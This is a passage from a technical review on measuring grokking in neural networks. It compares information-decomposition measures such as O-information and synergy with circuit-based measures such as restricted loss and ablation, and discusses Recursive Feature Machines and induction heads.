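A restricted loss designed for addition is useless for a network that learns grammar, whereas O-information is defined for networks trained on either task. However, the same value of a measure can mean different things on different tasks. Howe's alarm thresholds did not transfer between modular arithmetic and images, and the spectral entropy at which networks grokked varied between tasks.

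Some circuits serve many tasks. The previous-token head appeared before induction in several families of language models, and induction helps with any text that repeats itself. The range of tasks a mechanistic measure covers therefore depends on how widely networks reuse the circuit it tracks.

### Interactions between parts

The third complaint is wrong about circuits, because the accounts of the addition circuit and the induction head both describe interactions. The addition circuit multiplies a sine wave in *a* by a sine wave in *b*, and an induction head depends on a previous-token head.

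The complaint does apply to one common test, deleting components one at a time. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, deleting just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary unless they are deleted together. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples. Researchers cannot test every group, but a statistical measure could help them choose which groups to test.

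A sudden improvement doesn't prove that parts of a model have begun to cooperate. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions were largely additive, yet the overall transition was sharp.

### The current defence of information decomposition

In a position paper of October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should use information decomposition to make claims of emergence precise. On their criterion, a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the decomposition is

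I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique(X₁) + unique(X₂) + synergy.

The information each source gives alone equals the redundancy plus that source's unique part. This makes three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the four, and they disagree about how.

The examples that Riedl and Rosas discuss mostly use the minimum rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). An alternative definition, BROJA, defines synergy as the information that could be removed without changing how X₁ or X₂ alone relates to Y. A third, synergistic disclosure, measures how much a signal could reveal about Y while revealing nothing about X₁ or X₂ individually. The table gives the synergy, in bits, when X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits.

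| Target | Minimum rule | BROJA | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of the two bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The pair of bits itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy for two independent bits. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can give redundancy for uncorrelated sources. They reply that many definitions agree in practice, but accept that some of the aims behind these definitions are incompatible and that none is best for every purpose. A researcher who reports rising synergy before grokking should therefore check that it also rises under a second definition.

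The number of terms grows so fast with the number of sources that the full decomposition becomes intractable at about six sources. O-information avoids this problem, but it measures only the net balance between redundancy and synergy, so it can hide large amounts of both. Total correlation, the sum of the variables' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, measures how strongly the variables depend on each other overall.

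| Three variables | O-information | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one fair bit | +1 | 2 |
| Independent fair bits | 0 | 0 |
| Each holds a copied bit and one bit of an exclusive-or triple | 0 | 3 |

If a network starts in the state described by the top row and its O-information falls from 1 to 0, it may have lost its redundancy, or it may have kept all of it and gained an equal amount of synergy. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting a measure of strength, such as total correlation, alongside the balance, as well as a random baseline of the same size. The two separate curves of Clauw and colleagues reduce this ambiguity, but each value is still a balance.

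Riedl and Rosas also explain why they conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. When several parts each carry information about the answer, adjusting any of them lowers the loss, so training finds such representations first. When the parts carry the information only jointly, adjusting one weight barely helps, and on this account training stalls until it finds a coordinated configuration. This explanation fits poorly with parity learning, where Barak and colleagues showed that the relevant weights get a small but consistent push from the start.

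Their proposed test is specific, which improves on reading phases off a curve. The conjecture requires O-information to switch from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and a penalty on O-information to delay the jump. It fails if O-information drifts smoothly with training accuracy. Other outcomes are possible, such as the opposite switch that Pomarico and colleagues found in class scores. Even if the conjecture passed the test clearly, O-information would not forecast the jump, because it would change during the jump rather than before it.

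The choice of target also limits the approach. If the target is the correct answer on unseen examples, computing the synergy requires test labels, which could be used to compute the test loss directly.

Riedl and Rosas rank claims about synergy in five levels: detection, localisation, causal identification, control and prediction. For language models, they cite experiments for every level except prediction, for which they list only conjectures.

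### What a circuit adds

A change in entropy or synergy shows that a network is reorganising. Restricted loss is more specific, because it measures how well the network could already add if nothing interfered. However, researchers have to know the circuit before they can compute it.

Researchers can also test a circuit by deleting it, but the result may depend on how they delete it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), two forms of deletion gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on a different input. If a neuron always outputs 5, zeroing it may disrupt the layers that follow, but resampling changes nothing because it replaces 5 with 5.

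A deletion test can rule out an explanation, but passing one does not show that the explanation is unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests perfectly.

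How much this harms a progress measure depends on what it measures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) distinguishes the algorithm a network follows from the circuit, which is how its neurons carry out that algorithm. Changing the learning rule so that neurons shared credit more equally raised the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the network still used the same kind of periodic computation. A count of active neurons, like the one Merrill and colleagues used, would differ greatly between the two networks. Restricted loss should be much less affected because it depends on the waves in the outputs.

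A circuit measure can distinguish the right structure from a look-alike, which is the most important argument for using one to avoid false alarms. For example, Fourier alignment stayed low in the MLP whose falling entropy would have raised a false alarm. Howe points out that earlier methods of speeding up grokking, such as changing the optimiser or the weight norm, do not specify which structure the network should build. These methods could not show whether the right structure matters, so Howe compared correct groupings with equally strong wrong ones.

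But the right structure may be present long before a network can use it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs on modular addition that had an accuracy of only 0.40 per cent. Replacing all their weights with ideal waves, using frequencies and phases extracted from the original weights, raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent. The same procedure recovered substantial accuracy from checkpoints before grokking. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already largely encoded during memorisation. However, the ideal waves come from prior knowledge of the solution, so this conclusion depends on the same replacement achieving little in an untrained network. If the conclusion is right, finding the structure early does little to predict when the network will generalise.

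Test performance can also improve without the expected circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) calls this "fake grokking" and reports it in transformers that combine facts. In the same study, models followed identical reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, so the presence of those paths could not have predicted which models would grok. A circuit measure that stays flat during fake grokking fails to predict test accuracy, but it may still be the more useful measure for checking whether the network learned the intended computation.

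### Kernel machines that grok

Many proposed measures and explanations assume a neural network, but Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking without one, using a kernel machine. A kernel machine predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example, with a weight on each example. Solving linear equations gives the weights that fit the training set exactly.

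An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed notion of similarity. Theirs, a Recursive Feature Machine, updates it in rounds:

1. Fit the training set exactly.
2. Measure how strongly each direction in the input affects the outputs, using the average gradient outer product (AGOP). This is the average of JJᵀ over the training examples, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.
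3. Use the square root of this matrix to decide which directions count most towards similarity in the next round.

For example, if the fitted function is f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, the AGOP has 9 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so the next round compares inputs by x₁ alone.

Mallinar and colleagues trained this machine on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The training loss was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss was roughly constant. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100 per cent. The loss on the correct answer alone followed the same curve, so averaging over the 61 possible answers had not hidden gradual progress.

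Two other quantities did improve gradually during the flat period. One is circulant deviation. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, so entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges. Circulant deviation is the sum of squared deviations from the mean along each such diagonal, divided by the sum of all squared entries. The 2-by-2 identity matrix scores 0, and changing one of its 1s to 0 raises the score to 0.5.

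The other, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and that of the finished model.

Both circulant deviation and AGOP alignment depend on hindsight. Circulant deviation requires knowing that the solution has circulant blocks and, for multiplication and division, that they appear only in discrete-log order. AGOP alignment requires no understanding of the solution, but it can't be computed until training ends, so it is useless during a run.

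Mallinar and colleagues call all such measures "a posteriori", including the Fourier gap. The label fits circuits found in trained networks, but it fits parity less well because the experimenter knows the relevant bits in advance. They also conclude that no simple progress measure exists without a trained model or some insight into its algorithm. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the measures that failed were training loss, test loss and accuracy, and they did not try most of the task-independent alternatives. The definitions of other measures suggest which could apply to the kernel machine.

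| Measure | Could it apply? |
|---|---|
| Oscillations in the training loss | No, because the loss is always zero |
| Commutator defect | No, because there are no gradient steps |
| Weight norm | Not directly, though the fitted function has a norm of its own |
| Synergy between hidden neurons | No, but synergy between outputs could |
| Restricted loss | Yes, because it needs only the outputs for all pairs |
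| Effective rank of the feature matrix | Yes, and without knowing the solution |

The effective rank might mislead an observer who expects it to collapse. A solution of rank 4 exists for modular arithmetic, but neither the kernel machines nor the neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues studied learned low-rank features. Restricted loss looks more suitable. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with certain circulant features, trained on the whole table, carries out the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues describe. But the kernel machine uses every frequency, so restricted loss would have to keep them all.

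They argue that explanations based on weight size or circuit efficiency cannot be general, since grokking also occurs in a kernel machine, which has no network weights. This rules out the weight norm as the cause of all grokking, but it could still be a cause in neural networks, where holding the norm fixed changed the grokking time. Kernel machines also have some preference for small solutions, because solving their equations gives the function with the smallest norm, as the kernel defines it, among all those that fit the training data.

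Their best evidence that circulant structure matters comes from supplying it directly, a test that a progress curve alone cannot provide. When they transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, ordinary kernel machines learned modular addition without feature learning. The same was true of multiplication after reordering. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs without the transformation.

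### Whether the two kinds compete

In practice, proponents of the two kinds of measure recommend much the same approach. Clauw and colleagues present O-information as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, to find groups of neurons worth examining. Riedl and Rosas say that decomposition describes a system's behaviour and advise researchers to support claims about mechanism with ablation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used synergy to rank attention heads before ablating them. The two approaches conflict only when someone treats synergy as an explanation in itself, or treats a circuit found in one network as a measure for all networks.

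Barez and colleagues set out a workflow that uses both kinds of knowledge. Researchers first detect a transition, then measure the internal structures behind it, attribute it to components and ask why it happened. They can detect a transition without already knowing the circuit. POLCA, for example, splits the changes in each example's loss along a few main directions of training and groups examples with similar curves. It can reveal concepts that a model learns abruptly even when the average loss shows no abrupt change.

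Induction heads are the most complete example. Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the training loss, traced it to these heads, and then changed how the circuit forms by building the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation, so that a single layer could complete the circuit. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models went through the transition earlier than they did without the change. This intervention tests whether the circuit's formation causes the ability to develop, which deleting a head from a finished model cannot do.

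*ILDR* (2026) completes only the detection step, reporting an early signal based on the geometry of a network's representations.

| Operation | Signal | Grokking time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Multiplication | 3,500 | 3,900 | 400 |
| Division | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |

The paper attributes the longer lead on division to the difficulty of modular inverses and suggests that the embedding learns the right structure before the output layer can use it, but notes that this is unconfirmed. Knowing the circuit could help test this suggestion. In discrete-log order, division becomes subtraction, and taking an inverse only changes a sign. If the suggestion is right, the embedding should already contain clear waves in that order at step 6,200, and a new output layer trained on that embedding should generalise much sooner.

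The same check could screen out false alarms in new runs of a familiar task, but it could not catch a transition that the detector missed. On an unfamiliar task, researchers would learn from the alarm only when to start looking for a circuit. They can pause the training of a small network while they look, but pausing a large training run is expensive.
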